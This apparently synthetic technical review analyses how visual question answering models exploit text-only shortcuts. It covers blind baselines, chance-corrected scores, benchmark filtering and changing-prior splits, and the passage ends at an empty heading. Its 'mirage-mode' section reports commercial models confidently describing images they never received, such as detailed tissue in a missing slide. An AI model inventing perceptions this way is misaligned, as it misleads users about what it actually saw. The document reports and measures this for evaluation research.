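# Text-only shortcuts in visual question answering models and what they imply for cross-modal concepts

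## Visual question answering, language priors and three meanings of a cross-modal concept

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about a given image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" for a photograph of a pizza. Although the task appears to need both vision and language, models often return whatever answer the wording of the question makes likely. For example, they answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, which is correct for most photographs of bananas. A high VQA score is not evidence that a model has concepts joining vision and language if the score comes from the question alone.

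*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and introduced the dataset now called VQA v1. Its main part has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes, three per photograph. Crowd workers wrote the questions to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and were told to ask only questions that require the image. Ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer gets full marks if at least three of those workers gave the same answer, and otherwise a third of a mark for each worker who did. Almost nine in ten of the workers' answers are a single word.

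### Classifiers and vision-language models

Because the answers are so short, most systems from about 2015 to 2021 scored a fixed list of candidates and returned the highest-scoring one, rather than generating text. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover about 83% of those in the training and validation data. The model in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which won that year's VQA Challenge, used the 3,129 answers that occur more than eight times in training.

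Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, write the usual design as a chain of functions, which in simplified notation is

f(I, Q) = c(m(e(I), g(Q)))

The encoder e turns the image I into vectors, g does the same for the question Q, m fuses the two, and the classifier c gives every candidate answer a score. The 2017 winning model encodes the question as one vector and the image as a set of vectors, one for each region. It uses the question to weight the region vectors, sums them into a single image vector, passes the image and question vectors through a further layer each, and multiplies the results element by element. The last layers turn the product into 3,129 scores.

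A present-day vision-language model (VLM) generates its answer as text instead of choosing from a fixed list. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a connector maps them into the space in which a large language model represents words. The language model then continues the combined sequence of image and question with an answer. It has usually been trained on a vast amount of text before it receives any images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes this order, language first and vision afterwards, as the implicit assumption of much training that joins the two inputs late. In its experiments, all with a budget of one trillion tokens, training in separate stages gave worse results on visual tasks than training on everything at once, in all six stage orders tested. Those experiments did not test whether the usual order also makes a VLM rely more on the question,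 but a VLM trained in that order can begin its visual training with expectations about bananas that it learned from text.

### The language prior and the target

A VQA model should learn P(A|Q,I), the probability of each answer A given the question Q and the image I. The language prior is P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question alone, as the model learned it from its training data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) treats reliance on this prior as a form of shortcut learning. It is a unimodal shortcut, a rule that predicts the answer from one input alone, which in VQA is nearly always the text. Multimodal shortcuts predict the answer from words and visible objects that occur together, without the reasoning the question requires. For example, a model that answers "surfing" whenever the question contains "doing" and the image contains a surfboard uses the image,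 but it will be wrong about a man waxing his board in a garage.

An invented example shows how much the prior can help a model. Suppose a test has 100 photographs, each with the question "What colour is the banana?" The correct answer is yellow for 80 of them, green for 15 and brown for 5, the same proportions as in training. One model ignores the image and always answers "yellow". Another uses only the image, gets each colour right 80% of the time, and splits its errors evenly between the other two colours. A third reads the image with the same error rates but weighs each reading by how common the colours are.

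| Colour in the photograph | Photographs | Correct: prior only | Correct: image only | Correct: image weighed with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 80 | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Green | 15 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Brown | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 | 84 |

The blind model and the model that uses only the image get the same total score, but their rows differ. The rows also show that the best of the three models uses the prior, which makes it get every brown banana wrong. With vision this poor, "yellow" is still more likely to be right, because a reading of "brown" comes from a misread yellow banana 8 times (a tenth of 80) for every 4 times that it comes from a brown one. If vision improves to 98% correct, with 1% going to each wrong colour, a reading of "brown" comes from a yellow banana 0.8 times for every 4.9 times that it comes from a brown one, and a model that still answers "yellow"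 is making a mistake.

A good reasoner also uses priors, but does not let them override plainly visible evidence. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between "good" language context, where the words "what colour" narrow the candidates to colours, and "bad" language bias, where the word "bananas" determines which colour. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) distinguish what a question asks the model to recognise in the image from the sort of answer it calls for. They hypothesise that models which do not separate the two learn from the training pairs that plates are plausibly white, and then rely on that more than on the particular plate in the picture. Such a model lacks grounding, which is the dependence of the answer on the visual evidence that the question asks about.

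### Why training favours the prior

Most of these classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which for a single question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In the banana example, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 3,000 candidate answers has a loss of about 8.01 (with natural logarithms). Once it has learned that the question calls for one of three colours, and spreads its probability evenly over those, the loss is 1.10. Learning the 80/15/5 split lowers it to 0.61. The classifier can get this far without the image, so vision can remove only the remaining 0.61. The drop from 8.01 to 1.10 comes from the useful kind of language context. The smaller drop from 1.10 to 0.61 comes from the yellow bias, which also lowers the loss before the network has learned anything about colour in pictures. Cadene and colleagues make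 the same point about real data, noting that the dataset has too few bananas of other colours to push a model towards using the image.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that the early lead of one input often lasts. Their greedy learner hypothesis is that a network with several inputs comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They measure this with a conditional utilisation rate, the relative drop in accuracy when a part of the trained network that had access to both inputs loses one of them. In a network that classified hand gestures from colour video and depth data, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the network gained almost no accuracy from colour once it had depth.

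This supports the account of VQA only by analogy. Wu and colleagues cite VQA as motivation but ran their experiments on other tasks, with networks that have a separate output and a separate loss for each input, unlike the usual VQA classifier. The loss arithmetic also doesn't determine by itself what a network learns first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows a toy case in which the network learns first from the input that lowers the loss less. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that joint training can go through a phase of using one input, and that this phase can leave a persistent bias. For VQA specifically, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that regularities in the world and in language tend to be a simpler signal to learn from than images are.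 That seems plausible for a six-word question beside a photograph, but they offer it as an explanation for the results and did not measure it directly.

### VQA v2 and its image pairs

VQA v1 contains many such regularities. For example, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of its questions that begin "What sport is". Part of the skew comes from the world and part from how the workers wrote the questions. They could see the picture as they wrote, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

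Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to weaken these priors by balancing the answers question by question. In v1, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Making all answers equally common overall would not have been enough, because P(A) can be even while P(A|Q) is still skewed. For each image and question in v1, a worker saw the 24 most similar images, measured by the distance between their vectors in an image-recognition network, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly double the size of v1. A model without the image cannot tell the two pictures apart, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

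The pairs also allow a finer test than overall accuracy. After training on the unbalanced data, one attention-based model gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in only 13.5%. Training on the balanced data raised the share of pairs it answered correctly to 17.7%, but the model still gave the same answer to both images in 49.4% of pairs, even though the difference between the images changes the answer for people.

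The balancing is incomplete. For 22% of the v1 questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 images. One typical reason was that the answer they needed is rare. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with the standard example, "What color is the banana?", for which none of the neighbouring images showed a banana of another colour. In about 9% of the questions, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. Across question types, the average entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread, rose by 56%. But Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, found that "2" still makes up 27% of the training answers to "how many" questions in v2, against 31% in v1. The training and test questions of v2 also have much the same answer distribution, so a prior learned in training still helps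 on the test set. Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data into VQA-CP to break that match.

### What "cross-modal concept" can mean

Researchers cannot tell what a model represents from its answers alone, so they also examine its internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations to test whether they contain readable information about something. *Tri-PvP* (2026) fits a logistic regression at each layer of two current multimodal models to find where a bias towards one input becomes detectable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can inspect each feature by looking at the images and texts that activate it.

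Suppose such a study finds a feature for yellow. The claim that the model has a cross-modal concept of yellow could then mean three things. It could mean that the model has a shared feature, which responds to the same content in images and text, such as a yellow patch and the word "yellow". It could mean that there is a cross-modal interaction, in which the effect of one input on the output depends on the other, so the output is not a sum of a text part and an image part. The strongest reading is that the model makes visual use of the feature, so that changing the visual evidence changes the feature, and that change alters the answer.

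A model can have any one of these without the others. It might have a shared feature for yellow that plays no part in its answers to banana questions, because it answers them all from the wording. A model can also have interaction without a shared feature. The 2017 classifier multiplies the image and question vectors element by element, which builds in an interaction, but the multiplication doesn't require a given position to stand for the same content in both vectors. Nor does interaction guarantee visual use. The image might change the model's confidence in "yellow" by an amount that depends on the question, but never change which answer ranks first.

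A model can use vision without a shared feature or any interaction between image and question. For example, it could add one set of scores from the question to another from the image. The words "what colour" would raise the scores of all colour names equally, and a feature that responds only to green regions of the image would raise the score of "green", whatever the question. Given a photograph of a single green banana, this model would answer "green", and if the banana were yellow, a similar feature for yellow would make it answer "yellow". But if the green banana lay in a red bowl, the model could not give the correct colour for both objects, because the difference between the image scores for "green" and "red" would be the same whichever object the question was about.

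Blind baselines, which withhold the image, show how well a model can score from the text alone. Changing-prior benchmarks, counterexamples and image ablation (removing or altering part of the picture) test whether the answer follows the visual evidence, but they don't identify the internal feature responsible. Interaction measures test whether the output is more than a sum of separate text and image contributions. Probes and sparse autoencoders can find shared features, but showing that the model uses such a feature to process the image requires intervening on it and checking whether the answer changes.

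## Blind baselines and how much can be answered without the image

Researchers obtain a blind baseline for a VQA benchmark in two ways. They can train a separate model on only the questions and answers, which measures how much of the test a learner could get right from the text. Or they can take a finished model that normally receives images and omit the image at test time. The second method takes much less compute, and for commercial models it is usually the only one outsiders can use. But its score depends on how the model handles a missing image as well as on how many questions can be answered from the text.

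### Question-only models on VQA v1 and v2

Some baselines need hardly any training. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every VQA v1 question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions. Answering "yes" to every question in the dataset scores 27.4%. In the 2017 paper that introduced VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues gave each question the most common training answer for its first few words, such as "tennis" for "What sport". This scored 35.1% on VQA v1 and 32.1% on VQA v2.

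They also tested a blind LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word and is trained without images. It scored 48.2% on v1 and 43.0% on v2, while a version that also received the image scored 54.4% and 51.6%. On v1 the blind LSTM beat the first-few-words rule by 13 points, a gain that must come from the rest of the question. Besides linking "how many" to "2", the network had evidently learned which answers go with particular nouns and verbs.

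| Answer type | v1, question only | v1, with image | v2, question only | v2, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 79.1 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Number | 33.7 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| Other | 28.8 | 40.5 | 27.2 | 39.9 |
| All | 48.2 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 51.6 |

On v1, the image added less than one point each on yes/no and number questions, so almost all of the gain came from the other questions, such as those about colours, objects and activities. On v2, the image helped with all three types, as one would hope from a dataset that pairs each question with two pictures.

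The blind score on yes/no questions in v2 is 68%, above the 50% expected if every question were in a balanced pair, where a blind model gets exactly one picture right. The score is higher because the balancing left many questions without a partner, or with one whose majority answer was the same. The marking rule also raises it, because agreement with three of the ten workers earns full marks, so "yes" and "no" can both count as correct on a contested question.

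The gap between blind and full accuracy also depends on how well the model processes images. Agrawal and colleagues tested the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which has a stronger image network and uses attention. It reached 61.0% on v1 and 59.7% on v2. These scores are 12.7 and 16.7 points above the same blind LSTM, about twice the earlier gap, on the same questions. A small gap can therefore mean that the answers can be guessed from the text, or only that the model is bad at interpreting images.

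### Commercial models without the image

Ten years later, the same check gives high blind scores on much harder tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the visual input. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level clinical questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two video tests, Video-MME and Video-MMMU.

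The prompts were identical with and without the image. On MicroVQA, for example, the prompt instructed the model to answer "based on the microscopy image" and to select exactly one option, even when there was no image. Asadi and colleagues call this mirage-mode because the models often describe the picture they did not receive. When asked to identify the tissue in a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail appropriate to that tissue.

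The mirage score, used to compare models, is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images. Averaged across benchmarks, each of the four models kept 70–80% of its accuracy without images. The average score across models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark.

The mirage score differs from the mirage rate, which is the share of responses that treat a missing image as if it were there, whether or not the answer is right. Asadi and colleagues measured the rate on 200 open-ended questions that never had images and found averages above 60% for all the models they tested. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests whether such responses can be detected from a model's internal activations. An invented licence plate number raises a model's mirage rate but not its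 accuracy, and accuracy is the relevant measure of how much of a benchmark score a model can get from text alone.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score does not correct for chance. VQA-RAD consists of 430 yes/no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with images and guessed randomly without them, its mirage score would be about 71%, which falls within the reported average even though the model made no use of the text.

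A simple correction starts from a model that can work out a share k of the answers and picks at random for the rest. If chance is c, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing k without images by k with images cancels the 1 − c and leaves

(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Asadi and colleagues give the counts for this calculation for three models on three of the benchmarks. They describe MicroVQA as having five options, which would put chance at 20%. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives a random baseline of 22.0%, so some questions must have fewer options. GPT-5.1 got 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) right without images and 61.5% right with them. Its score without images is 71% of its score with them. Subtracting chance from both scores lowers this to 57% if chance is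 20%, and to 55% with the more accurate 22%. The table uses 22% for MicroVQA, 20% for MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues ran with four options.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Ratio after subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 55 |
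| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

After the correction, the nine ratios range from 22% to 64%. These are still high for tests of visual understanding, but well below 70–80%.

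The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added for every pairing of model and benchmark. This would require every mirage score to be above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro is below 50% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Either the counts come from a different run or the claim is wrong for those two pairings. These nine rows also don't support the claim that medical benchmarks are the most susceptible. The three models average about 63% on each of the two biomedical sets and 64% on MMMU-Pro. If the medical sets do score higher overall, it must be because of Claude Opus 4.5 or VQA-RAD, where random guessing can earn half the marks.

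Gemini-3-Pro has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three tests. It may have better vision, or it may also have refused to answer more often without an image. Refusals count as wrong answers, so they lower the blind score without changing how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

The correction is also crude. A model that rules out two of five options and guesses among the other three scores 33%, which the formula converts to 17% of answers worked out, even though the model worked out none. So k is best read as a measure of how much the text helps, not as the share of questions it settles.

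### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs all the models without images, discards every question that at least one of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this discarded 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

Much of that would have happened by chance. Three independent random guessers all miss a five-option question with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so B-Clean would discard about 49% of a five-option test even if its text contained no clues. With four options, it would discard 58%. The discarded share is higher than this on all three benchmarks, so the text does help, but it would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of the questions can be answered without the image.

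If the wording of certain questions revealed their answers, different models should succeed blind on much the same questions. On MicroVQA they hardly did. After the cleaning, 240 questions remained, compared with about 219 expected if the three models' successes had been statistically independent. The evidence of shared cues is much clearer for MedXpertQA-MM, where 514 questions remained compared with 354 expected, and for MMMU-Pro, where 428 remained compared with 251. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored well above chance on MicroVQA without the images, so something in the text or in their training helped them, but apparently on different questions for each model.

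On the cleaned MicroVQA, accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini-3-Pro. These scores are near or below chance, but they do not establish that the models cannot read micrographs, because the cleaned set contains only questions that every model answered wrongly from the text alone. A model that gave the same answer with and without the image would score zero on this set, even if that answer had been an arbitrary pick. A good model should weigh the image together with the text, but on each of these questions the text would pull it towards a wrong option.

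The discarded questions also contain most of the evidence that the images helped. GPT-5.1 got 641 MicroVQA questions right with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Only 37 of its correct answers are in the cleaned set, so B-Clean removed at least 148 of these questions because one of the Gemini models had picked the right option without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, and take this as a sign that text had skewed the original order. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models that swapped places were 0.4 points apart before cleaning and 2.0 points (about ten questions) apart afterwards. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 8 points before cleaning and trailed it by 1.1 points (about five questions) afterwards. The new order could easily be noise, but the loss of an 8-point lead is harder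 to dismiss. They rightly warn that the cleaned scores are relative and valid only for the models used in the cleaning.

Averaging over many attempts makes a filter less prone to luck. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and asked five models from different companies to answer each question eight times without its image. It discarded a question only if the average accuracy was above 80% for yes/no questions or above 50% for the rest. In the worst case for a four-option question, each model picks an option at random and repeats it all eight times. At least three of the five models must then guess correctly for the question to be discarded, which happens about 10% of the time. If one correct model were enough, as in B-Clean, the question would be discarded 76% of the time.

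Even this stricter rule removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly every model gets right, along with faulty ones, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full pool and the filtered set. This suggests that questions answerable from text inflate scores more than they change the ranking, at least across a range of models this wide.

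### Where the textual cues come from

In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options add to the cues already present in VQA v1. Burgess and colleagues had twelve biologists write the questions for MicroVQA, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question, and most of the questions clearly needed the image. They then used a language model in the usual way to turn the biologists' long answers into multiple-choice items. GPT-4o scored 93% on these items without the images. Its written reasoning showed that it could rule out many wrong options from general biology, or because they were vaguer than the right one.

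They rebuilt the options in two stages. The first made the items follow medical exam conventions. In the second, one model answered the question and wrote down its strategy, and another rewrote the question and the wrong options to defeat that strategy. This repeated until the first model failed or the attempts ran out. This stage cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 46.8%. The biologists then checked every item by hand.

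Yet GPT-5.1's blind score on the finished test, 43.8%, is close to the 45.6% that Burgess and colleagues report for GPT-4o with images, and not far below the 50.3% for their human experts. A stronger language model may find clues that GPT-4o missed. But the test has been public since March 2025, so newer models may also have been trained on it. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which is consistent with the model having learned something about these datasets. We can't tell from a blind score how much comes from inference and how much from memory, even after subtracting chance accuracy or averaging over attempts.

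Asadi and colleagues trained a blind model, as earlier work did for VQA v1, on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On a held-out private test set, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions beforehand.

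This is strong evidence about ReXVQA, whose questions and options contain regularities that carry over from the training set to the test set and can lift a model's score above that of radiologists who see the X-rays. It's much weaker evidence about the frontier models, because a general model may not use, or even have access to, a pattern that a specialist model can learn from 100,000 examples. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, since they had the X-rays but not 100,000 worked examples of how the test phrases its right answers. Still, the result shows that a high ReXVQA score doesn't prove skill with X-rays.

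Test writers can limit textual cues with deliberate effort. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, present PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 hand-written questions on Polish culture and language. While writing the set, they gave models the questions without the images, and reworked or removed those that the models got right. To limit credit for guessing, they also rotate the options in each multiple-choice question through every position and give credit only if the model picks the right one each time. Random guessing scores 0.4% on these questions and 16.8% overall.

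| Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Ratio after subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking mode) | 71.5 | 31.8 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking mode) | 66.8 | 28.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 27.9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 2 |

These models are newer than the ones Asadi and colleagues tested, but the lower ratios are probably due more to the questions than to the models. Removing questions that a model answered blind is the same kind of selection as in B-Clean, so it accounts for part of the drop. The selection seems to have been weaker than in B-Clean, though. Heavy selection against lucky guesses would push blind accuracy on yes/no questions well below 50%, but it stayed between 48% and 54% across the models.

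Kołos and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which few others do, withholding the question but keeping the image and the answer options. GPT-5.4 still answered 47.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 62.5% when it also had the question. Often only one of the options fits the image. A benchmark that requires the image can therefore still be answerable without the question.

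The variation between subjects is just as large. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy with and without the image in ten domains, from chest X-rays and pathology to documents and video frames. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain. For 46.1% of the questions across all ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This measure again counts a question as answerable from the text if any one model succeeds, but luck cannot explain the result in the same way. At least one of five random guessers would be right on 76% of four-option questions, so many of these questions must be open-ended, or the models must often have declined to guess.

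Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training does so little to discourage blind answering. The lowest cross-entropy loss that a blind model can reach is H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q is known. With the image V as well, the lowest possible loss is H(A|Q,V). The difference,

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q),

is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. In the banana example it is the 0.61 that remained for vision to remove, provided that the photograph always settles the colour. In a domain where the image is worth very little, a model that ignores it is almost as good as the best possible model by the only standard that training applies. Ahmed and colleagues are careful to say that their accuracy counts do not estimate this quantity. The argument also concerns the best achievable losses, and doesn't show that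 any particular model stopped at the blind solution.

### A missing image also changes how the model behaves

Ordinary training examples always include the image that the question is about, so the training loss does not constrain what the model does without one. Its answers in a blind test might therefore reflect everything it could infer from the text, or much less.

Asadi and colleagues found that prompt wording alone affects accuracy. In what they call guess-mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, with a reason. It was less accurate than in mirage-mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Mirage-mode scored higher in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, guess-mode scored higher in 5, and they tied in 2.

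They suggest that the model has two modes, a cautious one when it is told the image is missing and another in which it behaves as though it had an image and can draw on subtler patterns in the test. That is possible, but the prompt itself could also explain the difference, because the extra instruction asks for a written justification and makes the prompt unlike the usual benchmark format. They compared the two modes for only one model, and they acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is inferential. Test writers often screen for text-only questions by asking a model to guess. Whatever the cause of the difference, that method would have let through questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without the image.

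A comparison between a VLM and its own language model supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a VLM built on the text-only Vicuna-1.5-7B. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA scored 39.8% and Vicuna 53.9% on the same text-only exam questions from two standard sets, MMLU and ARC. LLaVA was also far more overconfident, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.42, about twice Vicuna's 0.20. These questions never had images, so missing visual evidence can't explain LLaVA's 14-point deficit.

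A second experiment by Kim and colleagues does use VQA v1. On 4,500 test questions, LLaVA scored 88.3% with the photographs and 72.3% when a written description replaced each photograph. When they gave LLaVA a new picture that an image generator had made from the description alone, the score rose to 84.4%. The generator had no information about the original photograph beyond the description, but it may have filled the gaps with likely details, such as a yellow banana, which would help on a test full of typical scenes. Still, the result suggests that LLaVA handles the same information better as an image than as text, and that part of the drop in its score with descriptions comes from the lack of any visual input.

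If this holds for other VLMs, removing the image can understate how much the text reveals about the answers, because the model also handles a missing image badly. A language model trained or prompted on the text alone would better measure how much can be answered from the questions, but it would not show what the VLM does. The VLM's own drop in accuracy combines the effect of losing evidence with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Blurring or masking the image keeps some visual input but brings its own complications.

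### Answerable from text, but answered from the image

Even if these problems were solved and a blind score measured exactly which questions a model can answer from the text, it would not show how the model answers them when the image is there. Given a photograph of a yellow banana, one model might read the colour from the photograph and default to "yellow" only when there is no photograph, while another might answer "yellow" regardless. A blind test cannot distinguish the two, even though only the first grounds its answer in the image, because both are right with and without it.

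GPT-5.1 answered 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without. From these totals alone, it could have got anywhere from 55 to 456 questions right both times. For each of those questions, the image may have produced the answer, confirmed it or made no difference. The mirage score counts all 456 blind successes as performance that does not depend on vision, which is the most pessimistic assumption the data allow.

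A low blind score can rule out a text-only shortcut but not a multimodal one. Claude Sonnet 5 answers 4.4% of PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image and 61.3% with it, so its success cannot come from the text alone. It could still come from a shortcut that uses both text and image, such as answering "surfing" whenever the question contains "doing" and the image contains a surfboard, because that shortcut also fails without the image. To catch either kind of shortcut, the experimenter has to show the model an image for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

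## Changing-prior benchmarks, where common training answers become wrong

VQA v2 already contains many images that a model will get wrong if it answers from the wording of the question. For example, if most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", such a model will fail when asked that question about a photograph of a baseball game. To collect these cases in bulk, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged VQA v1 and VQA v2 into VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"). They kept the same questions, answers and photographs, and changed only which ones are used for training and which for testing.

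### How Agrawal and colleagues split the data

They pooled the public training and validation data, because the answers to the official test questions are secret. They then built the new training and test sets as follows:

1. Put all questions with the same question type and the same correct answer in one group. The question type is the first few words, such as "What color is the", and the dataset distinguishes 65 of them. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". The same question about a black dog belongs to another group.
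2. Go through the groups in turn and put each one in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each addition, list the words in the test groups' question types and answers that no training group contains yet. Find the unassigned group that covers most of them and put it in the training set.
4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in the training set.

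Each group goes entirely into training or test, so no pairing of question type and answer occurs in both. In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. The third step keeps most of the test vocabulary in the training set, so a model can still learn the word "baseball" from training questions that begin differently. About 99% of the content words in the v2 test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover almost 96% of the test answers.

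Many of the test photographs in VQA-CP v1 must also appear in training, with different questions. The training set has about 118,000 photographs and the test set has 87,000. Together that is as many as in all of VQA v1, even though VQA-CP v1 leaves out VQA v1's official test photographs. A low test score therefore can't come from unfamiliar kinds of scene.

### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each system once on the ordinary split and once on the new one. They used the baselines from the previous section and three stronger systems. The stacked attention network (SAN) uses the question to weight image regions in two rounds. The neural module network (NMN) parses the question and assembles a network from small modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts. MCB is the 2016 Challenge winner from the previous section.

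| System | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Drop (points) | Yes/no on VQA-CP v2 (%) | Other on VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 23.3 | 19.4 | 2.4 |
| Question-only LSTM | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 7.1 |
| LSTM with image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 14.4 |
| NMN | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.2 | 38.9 | 25.7 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
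| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 | 40.6 |

By design, the rule in the first row should score zero. It gets 8.8% only because the workers sometimes disagreed about the answer.

In the yes/no column, every system scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so the systems must have learned to prefer the wrong answer. The LSTM with the image did slightly worse on these questions than the blind LSTM.

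MCB's accuracy fell much less on "other" questions, from 51.8% to 40.6%, than on yes/no questions, where it fell from 77.9% to 41.0%. It got 40.6% of the "other" questions right although it had never seen those answers with that question type in training, while the blind LSTM got only 7.1%. So MCB was using the image for many questions and relying on the prior for many others.

The new split also reversed the ranking of SAN and NMN. SAN led by 0.4 points on VQA v2 but trailed by 2.5 on VQA-CP v2. A 0.4-point lead means little, but the same reversal occurred on v1, where SAN went from 1.0 point ahead to 2.8 behind. NMN still dropped 24 points, even though its modules follow the structure of the question. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that it learned the priors through an additional LSTM that reads the question.

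### What a drop means

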